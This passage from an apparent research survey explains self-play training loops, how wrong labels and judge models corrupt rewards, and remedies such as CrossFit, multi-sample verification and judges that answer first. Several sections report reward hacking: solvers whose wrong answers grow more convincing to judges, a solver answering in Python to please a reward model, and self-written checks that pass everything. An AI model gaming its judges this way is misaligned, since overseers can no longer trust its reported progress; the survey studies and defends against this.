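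If the solver fully adopts the proposer's mistake, all five of its answers match the proposer's, and the proposer gets no reward for the question. But five equal rewards also give the solver no training signal to change its answer. The proposer moves on to other questions, and the solver keeps the false answer.

### What the audit found

Chen and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B for three rounds, each with 18 proposer updates and 25 solver updates. At all 129 steps, they saved the source document, the label and the five responses that determined the proposer's reward. After training ended, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from the source and judged the saved label and responses against it.

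In the first round, false agreement, where the solver matches a wrong label, averaged 0.4% for the 4B model and 0.3% for the 9B model. Wrong labels more often led to lost credit, where a correct answer is marked wrong. By the third round, false agreement had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, while lost credit had fallen. The solver's answers in that round matched the labels 71.0% and 75.2% of the time but were correct only 66.9% and 68.9% of the time. About 9% of the 4B model's matches and 12% of the 9B model's were on a wrong answer.

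When a label was wrong, the solver also gave the same wrong answer in about 24% of its responses in the 4B run and 33% in the 9B run (false agreement divided by the share of wrong labels). If these rates were the same for every wrongly labeled question, they would be close to the 33% at which a wrong label gives the proposer the most reward. They probably vary, with some mistakes repeated every time and others never, so the proposer's reward from wrong labels was likely lower.

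Harder questions could explain a fall in accuracy, but by themselves they should make the question-writer and the answerer disagree more, rather than agree on a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues still treat false agreement as a sign of the feedback path rather than proof of it, because a question-writer that narrowed its range of questions could also produce more shared errors.

The audit depends on the judgment of a model, GPT-6 Astra, because Chen and colleagues considered it impractical for people to retrace the search behind every saved question. The model left about 14% of cases unresolved because it could not find enough support for a verdict, and these may include many invalid questions. It also took the source document as its evidence, so an answer that repeated an error in the document could count as correct. The figures for each round average the 43 steps of one run, so they do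 not show how much a second run would differ.

### Checking each label with more samples

Multi-sample verification (MSV), one of two remedies Chen and colleagues tried, checks the label before the question enters training. Without seeing the proposer's draft answer, the model answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it. At least two answers in each set must match, and the two majority answers must match each other. If they do, the shared answer replaces the draft as the label. Otherwise the loop discards the question.

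An earlier system used only the part of this check in which the model sees the source. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) gives the proposer a known answer and asks for a question that leads to it. The same model must then recover the answer from the documents the proposer found. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing this check lowered the average score from 60.0 to 49.5 on three general benchmarks and from 41.6 to 36.7 on four multi-hop ones.

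Lu and colleagues also found that a question can pass this check without having a definite answer. After reading five biographies, a proposer could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer among those five people but not in an open search. They made such questions less likely to pass by mixing four unrelated documents into the check. MSV's sampling without the source should also filter out most of them, because a model that hasn't seen the five biographies has little reason to settle on the same person.

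MSV is much weaker against a mistake the model makes regularly. Suppose the model gives the same false answer 20% of the time, with or without the source. If the samples are independent, that answer wins the majority in one set of three about 10% of the time and in both sets about 1% of the time. If the model gives the false answer 70% of the time, it wins one set 78% of the time and both sets 61% of the time. As self-play turns occasional mistakes into regular ones, the problem MSV is meant to prevent gets worse and MSV becomes less effective against it.

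In the third round, MSV lowered false agreement only from 6.1% to 5.7% for the 4B model and from 8.8% to 7.2% for the 9B model. Label truth for the 4B model did not improve.

*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a related self-play loop for search agents, uses a frozen copy of the initial model to judge whether the proposer's search results support the label and to grade the solver's answers. The frozen copy can't learn new errors during training, but it keeps all the errors the model started with. The proposer's reward also still depends on the performance of a solver trained on earlier labels.

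### Scoring questions with a solver that never trained on the source

The second remedy, CrossFit, changes which solver scores the questions but keeps the proposer's labels. Chen and colleagues divide the source documents into two groups, fixed for the whole run, and train two extra solvers, each only on questions from one group. From the second round on, each extra solver scores new questions from the other group. These scores set the proposer's reward, using the same formula as before. The main solver, which becomes the finished model, still trains on questions from both groups.

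If the engineer's biography is in group A, the solver trained on B has never been rewarded for answering Geneva. It will probably still say Switzerland 2% of the time, so the proposer's expected reward for the second question stays at 0.10. The wrong label can still mislead the main solver, but that mistake no longer earns the proposer a reward.

The table shows the audit of the third round, in percent.

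| Model and loop | Label truth | Solver truth | Agreement | False agreement | Lost credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary loop | 74.7 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 4B, MSV | 74.7 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 4B, CrossFit | 81.9 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 4B, both | 84.3 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 9B, ordinary loop | 73.7 | 68.9 | 75.2 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 9B, MSV | 77.0 | 72.7 | 78.8 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
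| 9B, CrossFit | 85.1 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 9B, both | 87.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

CrossFit cut false agreement by more than half in both models. It also had the lowest agreement for each model, and MSV had the highest, so a developer who compared the loops by agreement would have rejected CrossFit. With CrossFit, agreement is slightly below solver truth, so agreement no longer overestimates how often the solver is right.

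Part of the drop occurs because CrossFit changes which solvers' answers are audited. The audit covers the responses that set the proposer's reward, and with CrossFit those come from the extra solvers, which have never trained on the source in question. The main solver has trained on it, so its rate of repeating wrong labels may be higher than these figures. The rise in label accuracy, 7 points for the 4B model and 11 points for the 9B model, is better evidence that the loop itself improved, because the same proposer writes the labels with or without CrossFit.

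### Replaying the same questions

Changing the proposer's reward also changes which questions it writes, so comparing complete runs can't isolate the effect of the choice of scoring solver. Chen and colleagues therefore kept 3,000 saved questions and their labels fixed, and varied only the training history of the solver that answered them.

| Solver that answered the saved questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
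|---|---|---|
| Main solver, as in the ordinary loop | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Extra solver trained on the same sources | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Extra solver trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Extra solver, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Extra solver, questions split by source | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Split by source, half the training updates | 0.5% | 0.2% |

A separate solver makes little difference if it has trained on the same sources. Splitting the questions at random doesn't help much, because questions from one document end up in both halves. If a document yields four questions, the solver that scores one of them has trained on at least one of the other three with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. Any of those three can teach it the same misreading. All four questions have to go in the same half so that the solver scoring them has trained on none of them.

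The solver must have learned most of the shared errors in this set of questions from the loop rather than from pretraining. Every solver in the table started from the same pretrained model. If pretraining had caused most of the false agreement, the solver trained on other sources would have repeated those errors too, but it almost never did. On the same questions, the share of correct responses rose from 68.7% to 77.0% for the 4B model and from 71.7% to 86.8% for the 9B model.

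False agreement was much higher in the complete CrossFit runs (3.0% and 3.7%) than in the replay, probably because a live proposer adapts to its new scorer, while the replay used saved questions that could not change. The proposer still earns nothing for a wrong label unless the scoring solver sometimes gives the same wrong answer, so training now favours mistakes that solvers make even without having seen the source.

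### Effect on benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues tested the main solvers on 1,325 questions from the seven benchmarks used for Dr. Zero. A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The last two columns show the time reserved on Nvidia H200 chips for each run.

| Training | Score, 4B | Score, 9B | GPU-hours, 4B | GPU-hours, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 40.9% | – | – |
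| Search-R1 | 40.1% | 43.4% | – | – |
| Ordinary loop | 40.0% | 42.8% | 379 | 476 |
| MSV | 40.7% | 43.6% | 719 | 903 |
| CrossFit | 48.8% | 51.2% | 650 | 854 |
| Both | 49.1% | 51.5% | 990 | 1,281 |

The ordinary loop added less than 2 points to the untrained model's score, and MSV added less than 1 point more, or about ten questions out of 1,325. CrossFit beat the ordinary loop by 8.8 points with the 4B model and 8.4 with the 9B model. Its lead grew over time, from zero after the first round, when CrossFit had not yet taken effect, to about 4 points after the second. Multi-hop benchmarks gained the most, at 10.0 and 10.9 points on average.

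These gains are surprisingly large, given that CrossFit doesn't change how the main solver trains and removed only 3 to 5 percentage points of false agreement. It must have helped mostly by improving the proposer, which wrote more accurate labels and perhaps more useful questions. The replay doesn't test this explanation, because it measured answers to saved questions and not the benchmark scores of a solver trained on them.

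CrossFit also adds a lot of computing time, though less than MSV. It raised the reserved computing time by 72% for the 4B model and 79% for the 9B model. Halving the training of the extra solvers would reduce these increases to 36% and 40%, and it hardly affected false agreement in the replay.

### Errors that a split cannot separate

The two extra solvers share everything the model learned in pretraining. If the model had already learned that the engineer was born in Geneva, both solvers would give that answer, whichever documents they had trained on. Two articles about the same engineer can also land in different groups and contain the same error. Multi-hop questions can also connect the groups, because the proposer may start from a document in one and find its answer in the other. The proposer also works with both groups, so a flaw it develops while working with one can affect its questions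 for the other. Chen and colleagues did not test how well CrossFit works when the sources are connected in these ways.

Using a different model as the scorer would remove some of this overlap, but different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

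Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a less similar partner may not help much. They consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% without changing ρ reduces it to 6.8%. A partner that is less similar but also less accurate can therefore increase the share of false claims that both models accept.

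The two correlations come from an experiment with 15 open models from five families. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

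Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Both models judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. When the researchers applied this test to the models' written answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. The test can't expose a false belief that both models hold consistently. For example, if a proposer and a solver have both wrongly learned that the engineer was born in Geneva, they will both accept Geneva and reject Lyon, so the test will miss the error.

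## What happens when a model judges the answers instead of counting votes?

A majority vote only works if answers can match. Five out of ten solutions to an equation may give the answer 12, but ten resignation emails will all be different, so there is no most common one to pick. Loops that train on writing, advice or conversation therefore usually have a model read each response and score it. This judge may be the model being trained, a frozen copy of it, or a separate model from outside the loop.

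### From verdict to reward

The simplest method uses the judge's score as the reward. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), the solver earns the score that a judge gives its answer, plus a reward for using the required format. GRPO can use these scores as easily as rewards of 0 and 1. If four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, their advantages are about +1.2, +0.4, 0 and −1.6.

Another method uses the scores to pair a chosen response with a rejected one for the same question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference.

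Many judges are reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses and give each response a single score. In the standard version, the predicted probability that response A is preferred to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. The scores reflect what the people or models making the comparisons preferred, which isn't always the correct answer.

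Using a judge also changes what the proposer learns. The proposer often gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver a lower score, whereas under vote counting it learns to write questions that split the votes. The highest reward may then go to questions that nobody can answer well.

### Three systems for open-ended tasks

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both proposer and solver. An outside reward model scores the responses, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the average score. With an earlier reward model, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python code, even when this was clearly unhelpful, and higher rewards did not lead to better benchmark results.

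Kuba and colleagues switched to a more reliable reward model and added a second score to both roles' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model gives up to seven points for qualities such as a clear question and a comprehensive, well-organized response. None of the seven criteria explicitly covers whether the response is true. In one example from the paper, the proposer asks for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres, and the solver's design assumes the pressure there is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

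GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The self-play model won 40.6% of the comparisons, and a model trained on an existing collection of instructions won 40.9%. An untrained model would win about a third of the time against itself, because ties count separately. Adding self-play after training on the existing instructions raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. Without the frozen copy's score, the win rate fell to 40.0%.

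Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid using a judge at all. They argue that a judge's own ability limits what the solver can learn, and that the solver can exploit a judge's preference for length or formatting. G-Zero's proposer writes a question and a hint. The solver answers once with the hint and once without it, and DPO treats the hinted answer as the better one. The proposer's reward depends on how much less likely the hint makes the unhinted answer:

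δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token without hint) − log p(token with hint)]

δ is 0 if the hint changes nothing and about 0.69 if it halves the probability of every token. But a misleading hint can also raise δ by making the original answer less likely. If the solver correctly answers Lyon and the hint wrongly points to Geneva, δ is high even though the hinted answer is worse. Before training the solver, G-Zero discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ, which may remove some of these cases. The accompanying theorem still includes an error term for pairs in which the hinted answer is worse. Reported gains include 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 on AIME 2025.

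*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The judge starts as an outside reward model with 8 billion parameters, so the system depends on that model's preference data even though it writes its own questions. In each iteration, the judge trains on pairs of responses ranked without its own scores. The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's because only the solver is trained to answer questions. An answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

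Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, check these rankings. In the first iteration, it agreed with 87.9% of the first kind but only 21.1% of the second. The judge trains on equal numbers of both, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of its first training rankings, little better than chance. Agreement on the second kind later rose to 70% to 80%, while agreement on the first fell to about 66%.

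The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base in Chu and colleagues' tests, using each method's best checkpoint.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The first column shows that training on a judge's scores can make a model more accurate. Even with a frozen judge, the model gained 7.8 points on checkable tasks, compared with 9.5 when the judge was trained too. It stopped improving after about three iterations with the frozen judge, but improved through all ten when the judge was also trained. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, J-Zero gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and less than half a point on open-ended ones.

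### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Unlike these systems, the loop in Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* relies on the current model's own verdicts. Zhou trained the model with DPO on GSM8K questions, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can check exactly.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the solver, Qwen3-4B, reply in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode turned off. It solved only 20.9% of the test questions this way, although it can solve about 93% when it has room to reason. A hidden audit compared the model's final answers on 1,319 test questions with the dataset's answers, which neither the solver nor the judge had access to.

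After two rounds of self-play, the judge's pass rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy was 20.2%, averaged over three runs. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have thought the model had nearly mastered the test.

In a control experiment, Zhou used the same data and algorithm but based the reward on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. With the reward based on the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the reward, not from DPO itself.

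Because the solver and the judge are the same model, training could have made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the untrained model judge answers from before and after self-play. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers from after training were shorter on average than those from before, and they were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

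The effect doesn't appear in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

### Why accurate models leave less room for inflation

Let a be the solver's accuracy, f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts), and n the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The pass rate has two parts, the correct answers the judge accepts and the wrong answers it accepts:

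pass rate = a × (1 − n) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × n

The first term counts wrong answers that earn a reward, and the second counts correct answers that don't. In the search loop that Chen's team audited, the corresponding errors were false agreement and lost credit.

Before training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 0.209, its false-positive rate was 0.651 and its false-negative rate was about 0.036. The gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches a pass rate of 71.6% and an accuracy of 20.9%. In the run with the least inflation, self-play raised the false-positive rate to 0.906 and left the false-negative rate almost unchanged. With accuracy at 0.20, the gap was about 0.72.

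Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. The table applies the post-self-play error rates to solvers of different accuracy.

| Solver's accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap with f = 0.906 and n = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Zhou's other experiments fit this pattern. When the solver could reason in full on a set of similar problems, it started at 83.6% accuracy, and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the solver started at 89.3%, the gap was slightly negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. A poor judge can still produce a small gap if the solver gives few wrong answers. In the experiment with full reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of them.

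In self-play, if the proposer keeps the solver's accuracy near one half, a gap of up to 0.5 is possible no matter how capable the solver becomes.

Accuracy can also be low without an artificial format. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for recent coding problems with its reasoning turned on, and 30% passed the hidden tests. Before any self-play, the same model, acting as judge, accepted 44.5% of the faulty programs, which gave a gap of 0.275. Choosing the program that the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

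### More judges, same errors

A larger judge or one from another company might catch the errors. Zhou had several other models judge Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after self-play, without training these judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in the run with the least inflation.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the solver's own judge | 65% | 91% |
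| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

One panel passed an answer only if three models from different families all accepted it. Even so, it passed 55% of the wrong answers, and 65% on average over three runs. It passed only about 64% of the correct answers, so its approval was little indication of whether an answer was correct.

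In Zhou's explanation, all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Self-play makes wrong answers more plausible, which raises every judge's acceptance rate at once. Changing how the panel combines its verdicts doesn't help if more approvals always make acceptance more likely.

The panel fails mostly because each judge is too lenient, and only partly because the judges share errors. If their mistakes had been independent, the three judges would still have unanimously accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers.

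Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou next told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the response if it was uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The version that worked required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and accepted a response only if the two answers matched. Although the same Qwen3-4B judge could see the response throughout, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time. Hiding the response from the judge worked about as well on the full test set.

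The difference shows how strongly a visible answer can influence a judge that is free to give any score. The new rule also removes that freedom, since the judge can now approve only answers it produced itself.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong response only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate on the questions the solver got wrong. At 93% accuracy, that limit is 7%. The 1.2% rate is well below it, but 71.9% is about ten times the limit, so a judge with that rate can't have been answering independently.

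The protection weakens when the judge makes the same errors as the solver. The judge's false-positive rate is e × m, where e is its error rate on questions the solver gets wrong and m is the chance that a wrong judge gives the same wrong answer as the solver. A judge that gets 7% of these questions wrong and repeats the solver's mistake in a sixth of those cases accepts about 1.2% of the wrong answers. If it gets 60% wrong and repeats the solver's mistake half the time, it accepts 30%.

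Zhou's judge had an unusual advantage because only the solver had to answer without reasoning. In ordinary self-play, both roles may be equally capable, and the judge will often fail on the same questions as the solver. In Zhou's coding experiment, where the judge chose among 16 programs, making it commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

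If the solver's answer must exactly match the judge's own, the judge's answer acts as a pseudo-label, and the two can again agree on a wrong answer. Keeping the judge away from the solver's training sources, as CrossFit does for its scoring solvers, could make such agreement rarer.

Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training reward. In audits across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented false progress, but the solver's accuracy barely changed.

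### Checks that everything passes

A model can also learn to write the checks that a judge applies. In *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one model writes both solutions to science questions and checks for them, such as testing physical properties or working backwards from the answer. A fixed outside model with 235 billion parameters applies every check to every solution. On questions without known answers, a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes.

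The checks earn rewards too. On questions with known answers, a check's reward is the share of wrong solutions it rejects, but the reward is negative if the check rejects even one correct solution. Suppose two of four solutions are correct. A check that accepts both correct solutions and rejects one wrong solution earns 0.5. A stricter check that rejects both wrong solutions but also one correct solution earns −1. A check that accepts everything earns 0, so accepting everything is a safe choice when the model can't tell which solutions are correct.

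Without known answers, a solution counts as correct if it passes about 80% of the checks the model writes, so the labels come from inside the loop, as they do for CoVerRL's verifier. He et al. found that in this setting the model wrote many similar, superficial checks, such as whether the answer was in the right format. If every check accepts every solution, all rewards are equal and the solver learns nothing from them.

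The proposed fix first trains both roles on 4,000 questions with known answers. On later questions, a separate model converts each check into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A check gets a higher reward if it is close to the group's average, which discourages irrelevant checks, and if it differs from that average in a different direction than the other checks do.

On Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 61.6% before training and fell to 58.1% when the model trained without known answers or the added rewards. It reached 63.1% with known answers alone and 64.1% with both. The gain from 63.1% to 64.1% is two questions out of 198, so the evidence is stronger for the known answers than for the varied checks. Varied checks can also all miss the same error.

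Training the solver directly on the 235-billion-parameter model's verdicts, without written checks, lowered accuracy to 58.1%. When the 8B model wrote the checks and applied them itself, accuracy was 59.6%. Both are below the untrained model's accuracy, so neither a much larger judge nor self-written checks were enough on their own to improve the solver.

A judge may work better as a filter than as the source of labels. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions about images. The labels come from majority votes, but the current solver also judges whether each question is valid and whether the voted answer is correct, and the loop discards samples that fail either test. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and frequent switching between the roles, the average benchmark score fell from 50.4 after 20 steps to 44.9 after 60 without the filter, and rose from 50.6 to 51.7 with it.

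Xu and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to check the filter during training of Qwen3-VL-8B. The filter caught about 90% of the bad samples, and about 70% of the samples it rejected were actually bad. Neither rate clearly declined during training. One likely reason is that the solver is rewarded for matching a label, not for getting the judge's approval. But the proposer gets a small bonus when the judge approves its question, so it could still learn to exploit the judge in a run longer than 60 steps.

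### Tasks without an exact answer

Zhou could measure the gap because every GSM8K problem has a known answer. An email or a travel plan has no such answer, so researchers usually measure progress on open-ended tasks with another judge. GPT-4o scored Language Self-Play, and two other language models scored J-Zero. J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval score from 6.2 to 28.6, but the gain could come from better responses, a style that both the training judge and the benchmark judge score highly, or some of each.

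J-Zero's gains on checkable tasks suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. Its judge's accuracy also rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on a separate test in which the better of two responses has the plainer style. A judge that is less biased toward polished writing should be harder to exploit, but neither result shows how much of the AlpacaEval gain people would agree with.

Making the judge answer first doesn't carry over directly to open-ended tasks such as writing emails, because two good emails won't match. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves this to future work. For example, before reading any responses, a judge could list what a resignation email must contain. The responses couldn't influence the list, but they could still influence how the judge decides whether they meet each requirement. If training also rewarded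 the judge for writing the lists, the lists could become as easy to satisfy as Sci-CoE's format checks.

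## Does running code keep the answers true?

Many self-play loops take their labels from a code executor, the software that runs a program and returns its output, because polished wording can sway a judge model but not an executor. In most of these loops, though, the model being trained also writes the program.

### What the executor guarantees

*Absolute Zero* trains one model on puzzles about short Python programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and the executor runs the program to get the output. In some puzzles the solver has to predict the output from the program and the input. In others it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from a few input-output pairs and a short description in words. The executor checks the solver's input by running the program on it, and the solver's program by testing it on further pairs.

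A task enters training only if the proposer's program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and returns the same output twice. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

If the question is what a program prints, the executor's output is the true answer, whatever the model predicts. This guarantee doesn't extend to questions in words. Suppose the proposer asks how many numbers in the list [3, 7, 9, 7, 2] are at most 7. The answer is 4 (3, 7, 7 and 2). But if the proposer's program counts the numbers below 7, it prints 2. The program runs without errors and prints 2 again when rerun, so the executor accepts 2 as the label. A solver that reads the question correctly and answers 4 gets no reward.

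Most of Absolute Zero's puzzles avoid this problem because the solver sees the program. The exception is the task of writing a program from a description and input-output pairs, because the proposer also writes the description and nothing checks that it fits the program. The solver may notice from the pairs that "at most" means "below" in this puzzle, but it is then rewarded for adopting the misreading.

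The puzzles are still useful practice. Training on them raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised no mathematics problems.

### Three conditions for correcting a false belief

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) study which mistakes this kind of loop can correct. They define a false belief as a mistake the model makes consistently, and set out three conditions for training to correct one directly.

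The loop must first generate a task on which the belief leads to a wrong answer. A list without a 7 can't expose a misreading of "at most 7" as "less than 7", because both readings give the same count. The label must also contradict the belief, and it must be true for training to replace the belief with the truth. Finally, the solver must sometimes produce the label, because a model that learns from its own successful responses needs at least one.

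To test these conditions, Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to misread two phrases. The model learned to read "at most n" as "below n", and to count from zero in "the k-th smallest", so that it gave the third smallest number when asked for the second. They planted the misreadings strongly in one version and weakly in another. Before self-play, the strong version misread "at most n" in 92% of its responses to test questions whose lists contained n, and the weak version did so in 75%.

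In each round, the model wrote 2,000 to 3,000 usable tasks, each with a one-sentence question, a list and a program. The solver saw the question and the list but not the program, and answered eight times. The loop then used a method called expert iteration, keeping tasks on which one to seven of the answers matched the label and fine-tuning the model on up to two matching solutions per task.

### Whose program supplies the label

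Chauhan and colleagues took the labels from two sources: the model's own program and a program that the original, pre-fine-tuning model wrote for the same question. In a control, the loop trained on no tasks about either phrase. The table shows the percentage of correct responses to "at most" questions after three rounds.

| Run | Before self-play | Control | Labels from own program | Labels from original model's program |
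|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong misreading, run 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| Strong misreading, run 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 28 |
| Weak misreading, run 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 23 |
| Weak misreading, run 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 29 |

When the model's own programs produce the answer labels, errors in the labels are correlated with the solver's errors, because the same misreading produces both. Chauhan and colleagues audited 1,302 "at most" tasks, and in every one the model's program counted only the numbers below the limit, although "at most" includes the limit itself. Running such a program can't reveal the misreading, so the low scores in that column were almost inevitable.

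The original model's programs provide an answer key that is independent of this mistake. Some crashed, but they gave the correct count on 88% to 94% of the audited tasks. In the first run, which Chauhan and colleagues extended to six rounds, the share of correct responses reached 88%.

The independent key is a best case, since the researchers knew that the original model didn't have the misreading they had planted. A developer usually doesn't know which mistakes a model makes, and so can't pick a second model that is sure to lack them. Even the original model's programs sometimes counted from zero, on 5% to 8% of the "k-th smallest" tasks in the strong runs and on 26% to 34% in the weak ones. Kim and colleagues' comparison of 71 models suggests that a model from another company might share such errors too.

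Software testers face a similar problem. Chauhan and colleagues cite a study in which tests that a language model wrote after seeing the code caught 14% of faults, while independently written tests caught 25%.

### True labels that the solver never reaches

A correct label doesn't help training if the solver never gives that answer. In the first round of one strong run, the original model's programs gave the right label on 395 of the 428 "k-th smallest" tasks that the researchers could check. Only one task with this phrase entered training, because the planted model counted from zero almost every time.

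If the solver gives the true answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and less than 1% when p is 0.1%. After six rounds with mostly true labels, the model still counted from zero in 96% of its responses.

GRPO has the same limitation, so a wrong answer that has locked in under voted labels could persist after a switch to labels produced by running code. Sampling more responses or giving the solver a hint or a worked solution might help, but Chauhan and colleagues did not test these remedies.

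Training corrected the "at most" misreading more easily because the model occasionally answered correctly. As it did so more often, more tasks passed the filter. In the fastest run, 9 tasks on the phrase entered training in the first round, 38 in the second and 76 in the third. However, the number of tasks is a poor guide to progress. The fastest run reached 58% correct responses with these 123 tasks, while another reached only 29% with 195.

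In one later run, the "k-th smallest" misreading also became less common after the model had trained on only eight tasks about it. Its rate fell to 61% over the next rounds but barely changed in a closely matched run. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why the two runs differed.

### Mistakes about Python itself

The executor corrects mistakes about the programming language much more reliably, because Python's rules don't depend on the model. Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so 54.5 becomes 54. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base got this wrong in about 61% of its responses, for example by rounding 54.5 to 55. It also made mistakes in about 41% of its responses about division with negative numbers.

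In these experiments, the solver received the program and predicted its output. The table shows how often the solver still gave the mistaken answer after three rounds, in each of two runs.

| Source of the label | Rounding | Division with negative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Running the program | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Proposer's predicted output, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
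| Control without relevant tasks | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

The control shows that a belief can weaken without direct correction, perhaps because training on other tasks changes the same parameters. But in both runs, executing the program reduced both mistakes far more than the control did.

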